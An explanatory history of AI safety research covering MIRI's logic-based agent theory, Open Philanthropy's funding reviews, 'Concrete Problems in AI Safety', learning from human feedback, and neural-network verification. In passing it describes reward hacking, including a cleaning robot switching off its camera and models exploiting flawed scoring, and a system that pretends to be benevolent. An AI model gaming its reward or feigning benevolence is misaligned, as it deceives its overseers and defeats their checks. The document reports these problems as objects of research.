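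The safety of v₀ then follows by induction on the number of updates. The designers first prove directly that v₀ behaves safely before any update, which is Safe(0, v₀). For the inductive step, v₀ is safe through t + 1 updates if every version it might install is safe through t. Each of those versions came with the required proof, so the theorem gives Safe(t, v), provided that L(t + 1) is true. This proves L(t + 1) → Safe(t + 1, v₀), which has the same form as the statement v₀ requires of its successors. Each application of reflection uses up one cardinal, but each update also leaves one fewer to cover. A successor can reason in the same way about its own successors, and the designers don't have to fix the number of successors in advance.

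The final guarantee assumes L(t) for every t, which requires an infinite sequence of inaccessible cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinity, would supply such a sequence, and that set theorists often assume Mahlo cardinals exist too. For the safety of a file, this assumption is a minor worry compared with the usual contents of a trusted base. An error in the description of the hardware is much more likely than a contradiction in the theory of large cardinals.

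The result is weak for AI safety because "Safe" is only a placeholder. The theorem holds for almost any two-place property, and the paper's concrete example is that the number v is not equal to t + 1. Fallenstein and Kumar did not write the operating system and left "a self-modifying, self-verifying system" to future work. The nearest working program they cite is Milawa, a theorem prover that lets a user replace its entire proof checker. Milawa requires a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the old one could also have proved. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped to accept any new checker whose theorems are true, even if it could prove more than the old one.

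### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Soares and Fallenstein accepted that a practical agent will seldom have a proof that its plan works. They studied proof-based agents as a simplified case, partly because engineers already use formal logic where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. They also wanted a theory of *logical uncertainty*, the uncertainty of a reasoner who knows all the relevant facts but has not had time to work out what follows from them.

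Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts that a reasoner has not yet worked out. Someone who has not seen a coin land can assign a probability of 50% to heads and revise it after looking. But let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and so does "1 + 1 = 2 implies φ". The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfectly rational reasoner must then be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, without having calculated any digits of π. Logicians had known of this problem since at least 1950. One earlier proposal for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements had most of the properties people wanted, but two researchers proved in 2013 that no computer could even approximate it.

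*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a new standard, based on a market, for reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. Informally, each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share.

- A theorem prover works in the background and adds to its list of proved sentences each day.
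- On day n the reasoner publishes Pₙ(φ), its price for each sentence φ.
- A trader is a program that sees the prices on day n and decides what to buy and sell. It must do so in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The possible values are those consistent with what the theorem prover has shown so far. The *logical induction criterion* is that no such trader exploits the reasoner, and a reasoner that meets it is a *logical inductor*. The main theorem is that, for any theorem prover, some algorithm computes prices that meet the criterion.

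The algorithm finds prices at which the traders would not trade. Such prices exist because the definition requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader that bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would trade at every price. If its orders instead shrank smoothly to zero around 50 cents, it would stop trading there. The algorithm lists all possible traders and combines them into a single "supertrader", adding more each day. It then sets prices at which the supertrader cannot profit.

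Many other properties follow from the criterion, and the proofs tend to show that if the reasoner lacked the property, some trader could get rich from it. For example, if the price of a sentence swung between 30 and 70 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so every price must settle down. Or suppose that a fast program prints an endless list of theorems whose proofs get longer. A trader could buy each theorem while it was cheap and wait for the theorem prover to prove it. The reasoner must therefore learn to give the nth theorem a probability close to 1 by day n, even if its proof will not arrive for millions of days. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the same work, compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to believe Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas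 after verifying enough of the earlier ones. Where no fast program could find a pattern, the reasoner uses frequencies, so it gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7.

"Logical Induction" (2016) lists 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims. Its algorithm was designed to have only two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the paper proves that ten others follow. This is strong evidence that resistance to exploitation captures something real about good reasoning. However, the algorithm is inefficient and has no way to choose which questions to spend time on. It also doesn't become certain of a general rule as it sees more instances, but no computable method could do that while also being consistent in the limit.

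MIRI's *New paper* (2016) described the algorithm as "computable (though inefficient)", and Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm has to consider a growing list of possible traders every day, whether or not they are relevant to the question. The theorems describe what happens eventually but give poor bounds on how long it takes.

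### Trust in one's own later beliefs

Löb's theorem stops an agent from proving that whatever it later proves will be true. Logical inductors satisfy a weaker condition, which replaces proof with confidence. Its first draft is:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

Here ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time". If the reasoner learns that it will one day give φ a probability above 90%, it should give φ at least 90% now. This is a stronger condition than expecting its probability to stay the same on average. A reasoner that gives φ a probability of 50% could expect no average change and still be convinced that its later self would believe φ exactly when φ was false.

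Garrabrant and colleagues show that the first draft is wrong, because of a relative of the liar paradox. Let χ be the sentence "the later probability of χ is below p". If the reasoner learns that the later probability is above p, then χ is false, and its probability now should be close to 0 instead of p. The cure is to blur the condition. In place of a sharp test of whether the later probability exceeds p, they use a weight w that is 0 up to p and rises in a straight line to 1 over a short interval of length δ. The theorem is then:

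E_now[1(φ) · w] ≳ p · E_now[w]

Here 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and E_now is the reasoner's present expectation. The blurring works because a logical inductor's probability for χ settles at p, where w is close to zero, so both sides of the inequality are too.

A logical inductor also comes close to trusting its theorem prover. It cannot prove that the underlying theory is consistent, but if the theory is consistent, the inductor learns to expect no contradiction within any period that a program can specify, however long. Using probabilities thus largely allows the trust that Löb's theorem rules out for a reasoner that relies on proofs.

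This is the most interesting result of the programme, but it does not solve the successor problem. The theorem concerns the same algorithm's beliefs after more thinking, whereas a self-modifying agent has to judge a different algorithm and what it will do. The theorem also gives no assurance about any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Its beliefs could be nonsense for the first million days without breaking the criterion, and a single bad rewrite on one of those days could be disastrous.

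Later researchers kept working on the gap. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page lists a June 2018 post, "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löb obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents tile, but Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Switching to probabilities does not fully avoid the problem, since Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of Gödel's obstacles had reappeared in early attempts at probabilistic logic.

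### A theory of reasoning instead of certified code

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a precise statement of the problem that a smarter-than-human agent would be solving. None of this work tried to certify a program. They called program verification "absolutely crucial" for extremely reliable software, but left it out of their agenda because "a vibrant community" was already studying it. They took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can use his description to see what their shortcuts are approximating.

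Besides logical uncertainty and successors, the agenda's open problems included how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, and what it means to ask what would happen if a deterministic program did something it will not do. Soares and Fallenstein called these four topics "highly reliable agent designs". They treated choosing good goals, and designing agents that let people correct them, as separate problems. Solving all four would therefore have produced an agent that reliably pursued whatever goal it had.

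They argued that testing was not enough, and gave the example of two researchers who ran an evolutionary search on real hardware to find an oscillator circuit. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. But a proof about a simulated circuit would also have missed the radio.

Yudkowsky made the case for concentrating on self-modification more clearly in the October 2013 conversation about strategy, which MIRI (2014) published. He said that much of an AI system would not need rigorous treatment. He was content for it to include a vision component trained by statistical learning, for instance, so long as that component only supplied beliefs. He wanted rigour in the part that decides on changes to the system. He had little faith in statistical guarantees there, since ten thousand trials in simulation are not a fair sample of what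 a superintelligent system will meet in the real world. He was also pessimistic about adding a safe architecture to an existing powerful system. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, answered that safety work could enter at a later stage if people did more of it.

Even supporters disagreed about how the theory would make a machine safe. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found four different arguments for the research and described its supposed link to safer systems as vague. The most modest argument was that the research was useful for understanding some ways in which AI might fail. Another was that nobody could align an advanced system while still so confused about what reasoning and agency are. A third was that the research could produce a theory precise enough to build one safe agent from the ground up. The most ambitious was that it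 could produce a theory that predicted the behaviour of any agent, including an opaque one made by machine learning.

The theorems are secure. Löb's obstacle is a fact of logic, HOL4 checked the reflection principle, and logical inductors exist. But MIRI never proved a theorem connecting any of these results to an AI system that somebody had built, and outside reviewers pressed it on this gap before it abandoned the programme. Soares and Fallenstein had said that an explanation of why a practical system solves the ideal problem "must wait" until there were such systems. Garrabrant and colleagues hoped that engineers would eventually relate their approximations to an ideal algorithm with known good behaviour. For a neural network, that would mean proving how far its judgements can stray from those of a logical inductor after a stated amount of computation. The theorems about logical inductors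 give no useful bound of that kind, even for the original algorithm.

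## Why funders and researchers turned to machine learning, 2014 to 2024

When Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's agenda in 2014, few people did technical research on the risks of advanced AI. By 2017 OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain all employed safety researchers, who mostly ran experiments on machine-learning systems. The most successful systems used *deep learning*, which trains a large neural network by adjusting millions of numbers until it does well on examples. Nobody writes the rules such a network follows, and people can rarely read them after training.

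Funders therefore had to decide how much MIRI's theory was worth compared with the new experiments. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, studied the question in the most detail. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012.

### The review of 2016

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It first asked for MIRI's most noteworthy recent work and received five papers or results. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle for HOL. The other four were about logical uncertainty, and one of them was a result on logical induction that MIRI had not yet written up.

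Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student provided outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make AI safer. He and Christiano also reviewed the result on logical induction after MIRI presented it to them. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their views.

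Most reviewers found the work nontrivial but unimpressive. After talking to the advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. The comparison covered only the five submitted results. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

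Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was the main exception. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project and called the results an important milestone. But the reviewer noted that Fallenstein and Kumar did not seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which any self-updating program would need.

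The judgement about relevance did more damage. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. One expected that developers would be unable to prove strong claims about their AI systems and would instead train them to reason well, so that their reliability would be "ultimately an empirical question". Another adviser cared more about whether a given system behaves reasonably now than about what a reasoner does eventually. This adviser's example of good research was the correction of a bias in Q-learning, a popular training method that tends to overestimate how well things will go. The correction improved the performance of real systems.

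This part of the verdict was less independent than it might seem from the number of reviewers. Open Philanthropy had asked the outside academics to assess the papers' novelty, difficulty and scientific significance, while its own staff and advisers judged their effect on AI risk. All four advisers had just co-written a rival research agenda based on experiments, so they were partly choosing between MIRI's approach and their own. Still, Christiano, who had worked with MIRI and was the most optimistic of the four, did not persuade the others.

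Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It was unsure of its assessment because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and it credited MIRI with describing early on how hard it would be to give AI systems the right values. It also listed reservations unrelated to the theorems. Only one MIRI researcher, a recent hire, had much hands-on experience of machine learning, and MIRI's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream researchers reluctant to work on AI risk.

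### MIRI's reply and the grant of 2017

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that people would probably not be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they built. He wrote that making practical AI out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". He treated logic as a simplified case, as the 2014 agenda had, and hoped that studying where it failed would reveal what a theory of good reasoning was missing.

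Soares thought he and the advisers disagreed on two points. He expected much more difficulty than they did in making a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first. If he was right on both points, the poor fit between MIRI's theory and existing systems was a reason to build different systems.

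Before the reviews came in, he wrote down a 10% chance that outside reviewers would call the paper on HOL good and a 65% chance that they would say "meh". They liked that paper best. He also predicted that a lukewarm response was most likely for two papers on logical uncertainty, and he was roughly right. But these forecasts don't help settle whether the work was valuable, because MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress.

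In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half its annual budget. The size of the grant changed mainly because of one more review, a very positive assessment of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. On balance, the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it now thought there was a better-supported case that MIRI's research had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable.

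MIRI also raised $2.5 million from 358 private donors in its 2017 fundraiser (MIRI, 2017). Its annual spending grew from $1.65 million in 2015 to just over $7.4 million in 2020, so the theory declined while MIRI's income was rising. Other safety work attracted larger sums, however. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to a new centre at the University of California, Berkeley, 11 times as much as it gave MIRI that year.

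### Dewey's argument against highly reliable agent design

Dewey published his own assessment of the agenda's core in 2017. After many conversations with MIRI's staff, he found one version of their argument the most convincing. In that version, advanced AI will have an enormous effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once it is powerful enough. Developers who lack a satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even a small mistake could be catastrophic, so they should work out that account first.

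Dewey accepted much of this, but he mainly doubted whether a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning would apply to the systems people actually built. He pointed to AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Dewey had found no case of anyone using AIXI, or a similarly complete description, to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He expected any description that would help with advanced systems to help at least a little with current ones. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for.

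Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He offered Bayesian probability as a better precedent, since researchers often use it to justify and understand practical methods. Bayesian probability is a fair example of useful theory, but engineers can calculate with Bayes's rule or approximate it with well-studied methods, whereas MIRI had no comparable way to approximate a logical inductor.

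Soares also explained that he wanted the theory early because he feared that AI developers would make choices that looked minor at the time but caused lasting problems, as the designers of the C language had. In the early 1970s, they chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security flaws decades later. He did not expect every flaw to cause a disaster, and thought that a seriously flawed system would most likely just fail to work.

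Dewey also doubted the agenda because so few AI researchers had become advocates of it. He acknowledged that lack of interest could reflect poor communication. On the advice of a few philosophers, he was fairly sure that MIRI had made significant progress in decision theory, yet professional philosophers had largely ignored it. He thought poor communication was a weaker explanation in AI, because academics had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to design a system that lets people correct it.

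Dewey gave the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers build safe advanced AI, assuming that it matured and that researchers did little other work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for the other research he expected people to do.

Dewey instead favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Christiano had argued that this does not require a perfect model of what people want. With even a very rough model, a system would recognise that its user does not want to be killed, and that it should ask when unsure. People could then correct a system that started out roughly right. Dewey thought this approach would cope better with unforeseen problems than a formal theory, which requires researchers to notice and solve every critical problem before they build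 the system.

Dewey admitted that these arguments were loose and that little work had been done on them. The disagreement depends heavily on whether the problems of stronger systems show up first in weaker ones. Dewey expected that some would, so researchers could return to theory if experiments showed that they needed it. But he was also fairly sure that experiments on weaker systems would miss certain failures that appear only in very capable ones, including the one Yudkowsky and colleagues had warned of, in which a system pretends to be benevolent.

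A 10% chance was still enough for Dewey to support some of this research, especially since few others would pay for it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether the theory was useful, and he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to expand.

### The defence that theory removes confusion

MIRI's staff increasingly defended the research by saying that it made people less confused, which they called *deconfusion*. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, illustrated the idea with the history of infinity. Even the best mathematicians of 1700 ran into contradictions when they tried to subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but a student today can learn to avoid them. He thought people were similarly confused about words such as "optimisation" and "aiming" when they applied them to AI. Rice and Manheim report another comparison, that building safe AI without this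 understanding would be like trying to reach the Moon before anyone had invented calculus.

Soares valued logical induction even though machine-learning researchers had no use for it, because it provided a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody had been able to write down a few years earlier. This defence answers the complaint that the theorems were impractical, but it gives a funder very little to check. Soares acknowledged that outsiders would have to judge the progress mostly through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. An experimental programme could produce demonstrations within months.

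### The experimental programme

The advisers' rival agenda appeared in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out to describe safety problems that were "ready for experimentation today". They argued that researchers could study accidents in machine learning without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

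- *Side effects*: it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- *Reward hacking*: its reward is for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- *Scalable oversight*: it must learn which items to throw away, although it can rarely ask their owners.
- *Safe exploration*: it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift*: it learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

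These problems overlap with those that the formal tradition had met. Side effects, for instance, are a problem of specification, and Amodei and colleagues discussed several mathematical ways to penalise them. One is to penalise the distance d(sₜ, s₀) between the present state of the world, sₜ, and the initial state, s₀. A robot with this penalty would try to prevent all change, including changes that people were making. A better idea is to compare the present state with the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident.

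Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising a robot's *empowerment*, which measures in bits how precisely its actions can control the future. A robot with a single button that cuts power to a million homes has only one bit of empowerment, despite the harm it could do, because it can either press the button or not. No available formula captured what people mean by unnecessary damage. They saw this as a reason to test partial solutions in experiments, where a flawed definition could still be an improvement.

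The paper became a standard reference. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark and describes AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small simulated environments in which researchers can test for such problems. In one of them, an agent has to reach a goal without making irreversible changes to its surroundings. A student with an ordinary computer could try an idea there and compare the score with other people's, while newcomers had no starting point as easy in MIRI's agenda.

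Learning from human feedback became the programme's most influential method. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents for tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it.

1. An agent acts in a simulation and learns to maximise a predicted reward.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
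3. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that match the person's choices.

The predictor assumes that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Here R(A) is the total reward that the predictor assigns to clip A. If the two clips have equal totals, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's total is higher by 1, and to 95% if A's total is higher by 3. Training adjusts the predictor to give high probabilities to the choices people actually made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people make careless mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

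In the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", agents learned most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games tested without seeing the true score. They needed between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback from non-experts, who judged less than 1% of what the agents did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody had a good formula for scoring.

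This method avoids the step at which formal approaches had struggled most, writing a specification, by having a network infer one from examples. But nobody can read the inferred specification or prove that it matches what people meant, and an agent may find behaviour that the predictor rates too highly. Christiano and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting new comparisons throughout training. The people who give feedback can also be wrong in systematic ways. *B-Pref* (2021), which introduced a benchmark for such methods, warns that ignoring people's irrationality could lead the predictor to infer the wrong preferences.

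By 2026 AI companies routinely used descendants of this method to train their chatbots. It has worked well for making them helpful and getting them to refuse most dangerous requests. It gives much less assurance where people cannot judge the quality of the work, and models still learn to exploit flaws in how developers score them. Reward hacking and scalable oversight therefore remained open problems ten years after Amodei and colleagues described them.

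### How MIRI changed course

MIRI also moved towards software, though not towards the methods the laboratories used. In 2016 it added a machine learning agenda to its theoretical work. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff expected artificial general intelligence sooner than before. They cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to dominating the best in a few months without any major new idea. They also now thought it more likely that the first general systems would resemble existing machine learning.

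In the same year MIRI began a new programme, which Soares described in 2018. Its researchers looked for an alternative to *gradient descent*, the procedure that deep learning uses to adjust a network's parameters. They wanted one that was as widely applicable but produced systems people could understand and direct. They wrote software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. Soares did not want to work on making ordinary neural networks more robust, because he thought even major progress there would leave an advanced system too opaque to align.

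MIRI kept most of this work secret by default. It worried that a real insight into safe AI might also help others build dangerous AI faster, and its researchers said they thought more freely when they did not have to consider publication. Soares said the costs included less feedback from outside scientists, more difficulty recruiting and less evidence for donors. He also said that he had solved the original version of the tiling-agents problem and that a paper would appear soon, "Or, at least, eventually," but nobody outside could check the claim without the paper.

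The programme lasted about three years. Soares, quoted in MIRI (2020), said it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Progress had also been too slow for the time he thought was left. Some staff left, and others tried to salvage parts of the research. Work on the theory of agents continued on a smaller scale.

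At the start of 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI now wanted an international agreement between governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made politicians and the public more willing to listen, and MIRI had become more hopeful about such an agreement and less hopeful about a technical solution. One member of staff argued instead that research would remain MIRI's greater strength in the longer run.

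### Which explanation fits best

The poor fit with deep learning was the main reason for the shift. It was the advisers' strongest point of agreement in 2016 and central to Dewey's argument a year later, and MIRI accepted the premise. The problem also affected other formal approaches, including those MIRI had left to others. As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out, the usual methods of software safety engineering assume that people have explicitly programmed how a system is controlled. Nobody programs a neural network that way. Other researchers did prove theorems about small networks during these years, but only about narrow properties, such as whether a slightly altered image keeps its label.

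Short timelines made the poor fit more serious. If general AI had seemed 50 years away, a funder could reasonably have paid for work on an entirely different foundation. MIRI cited the lack of time in 2017, 2020 and 2024, so the evidence that short timelines influenced its own decisions is particularly strong. Short timelines explain the critics' views less well, because Open Philanthropy's advisers singled out the case in which deep learning succeeded within 20 years but also doubted in general that solving MIRI's problems was crucial.

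MIRI's distance from academia did its agenda some harm. Rice and Manheim note that no academic discipline had embraced or fully evaluated the agenda, although it touched on several. One enthusiastic reader from machine learning helped bring in $3.75 million, which suggests that more contact could have won more support. Yet Dewey and Christiano knew MIRI's work unusually well, and neither ranked it above the alternatives. Secrecy increased the distance after 2018, but most of the field had chosen experimental work by then.

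The evidence about incentives in the laboratories is mostly circumstantial. Christiano was at Berkeley and Amodei at Google Brain when they co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, and a year later both were at OpenAI. Laboratories offered salaries, computing power and the newest models. Methods such as learning from human feedback also improved their products, whereas a theory of ideal reasoning did not. These advantages help explain why experimental research grew so quickly, but they explain Open Philanthropy's verdict on MIRI less well, because Open Philanthropy had no product to sell. However, it took advice from people at the laboratories and believed that safety research would work best in close contact with the most advanced systems.

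## Proving properties of neural networks, 2010 to 2026

While the people most worried about advanced AI turned to experiments, other computer scientists were proving theorems about trained neural networks. This work began around 2010 and has continued since, with an annual competition from 2020. Unlike MIRI's theorems, its results concern the weights of particular networks.

A network computes in layers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies an *activation function*. The usual choice in this field is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

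### Checking every small change to an input

Changes to a picture that are too slight for a person to notice can make a network mislabel it. Verifiers therefore most often try to prove that no small change to a given input alters the answer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if:

for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ, the network gives x′ the same label as x.

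Here ‖x − x′‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value.

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. Because the inputs are physical quantities, people can state what good advice would be. One property requires that the network never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast.

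The ReLUs make such properties hard to check. Once the sign of each ReLU's input is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2^300 combinations of signs, far too many to try one by one. Earlier specialised verifiers had handled networks with at most 20 hidden nodes.

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is *NP-complete*. This means that a counterexample is quick to check by running the network on it, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve a huge class of other problems with no known fast method. They showed this by turning 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT is a standard logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r".

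1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not r" becomes 1 − r.
2. For each clause with terms a, b and c, the network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c)). The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is.
3. The output adds up the results. With n clauses, it reaches n only if the inputs solve the puzzle.

A verifier that can always determine whether the output can reach n can therefore determine whether any such puzzle has a solution. This works only if the inputs are exactly or nearly 0 or 1. The published proof has a small error here, because the extra nodes meant to exclude other values also allow 0.5. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 fixes it, since for x from 0 to 1 the equation holds only at 0 and 1.

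NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks can be easier to verify. Reluplex lets some ReLU equations be false while it searches, then corrects them one at a time. It splits a ReLU into its positive and negative cases only if it has to keep correcting it. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest often needed no splitting. Reluplex proved the "clear of conflict" property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in a total of just under eight hours. Another property took 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. It also found an input on which one network contradicted the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce.

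### Interval bounds and their looseness

Faster verifiers give up exactness and calculate a range that must contain each node's value. Consider a network with two inputs, a and b:

h₁ = ReLU(2a − b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b), y = h₁ − h₂

Suppose the network labels a picture "cat" when y is positive. At a = 3 and b = 1, h₁ is 5, h₂ is 4 and y is 1. To prove that the label stays "cat" for any change of up to 0.1 in each input, a verifier can proceed as follows.

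1. The input a lies between 2.9 and 3.1, and b between 0.9 and 1.1.
2. The sum 2a − b is smallest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 5.8 − 1.1 = 4.7. Its largest value is 6.2 − 0.9 = 5.3. In the same way, a + b lies between 3.8 and 4.2.
3. All these numbers are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.
4. The output y is therefore at least 4.7 − 4.2 = 0.5, and the label is always "cat".

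If each input can change by 0.25, the same steps give only y ≥ 4.25 − 4.5 = −0.25, and the proof fails. The label is still safe. Both ReLUs have positive inputs, so y equals a − 2b, which cannot fall below 2.75 − 2.5 = 0.25. The interval method gives a lower bound because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which would require a to be 2.75 and 3.25 at once.

An extreme case is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but intervals give a range from −1 to 1 because the method does not track that both terms come from the same x. In a deep network, the bounds usually get looser with each layer. Loose bounds can stop a verifier from proving a true property, but they cannot make it prove a false one. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

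### Sloping bounds, branching and added noise

The CROWN family of verifiers bounds each node with linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers, which preserves information about how the node depends on those inputs. For example, when x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) equals x, so the verifier can reduce a difference such as ReLU(x) − x to x − x and get exactly 0.

If x can range from −1 to 1, the ReLU bends at 0 and no single line matches it, but it lies between the lines αx and (x + 1)/2 for any slope α from 0 to 1. If the verifier bounds the two copies of ReLU(x) separately, its upper bound on their difference is (x + 1)/2 − αx. With α = 0 this bound reaches 1, which is no better than intervals, but with α = ½ it is ½ for every x. Verifiers search for good slopes automatically, much as training searches for good weights.

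The verifier closes the remaining gap by *branching*, which means analyzing x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 separately. In each case the ReLU is a straight line and the difference is exactly 0. With enough branching the method becomes exact, but each split can double the work, so the number of branches can grow exponentially. Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits needed.

*Randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed, avoids analysing the weights at all. It runs the network on many copies of an input with random noise added, and takes the most common label as the answer. Suppose that the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that the winning label comes up with probability at least p, where p is above one half. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every input within a distance of:

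R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. If σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is about 1.16. The distance here is straight-line distance, which combines the changes to all the input values.

This method works for a network of any size because it only requires running the network, but the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. The guarantee is also statistical, because p has to be estimated from samples, and each answer can take thousands of runs.

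### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The 2026 competition shows how far the field has come. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe networks with between about 100 and 138 million parameters. These are some of the problems:

| Network | Parameters | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers for simple machines | 1,000 to 4,000 | the controller keeps to its safety limits in a modelled environment |
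| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | every point in a box around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the advice suits the positions of the aircraft |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | the label survives a change of 1/255 in every colour value |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | the label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture |

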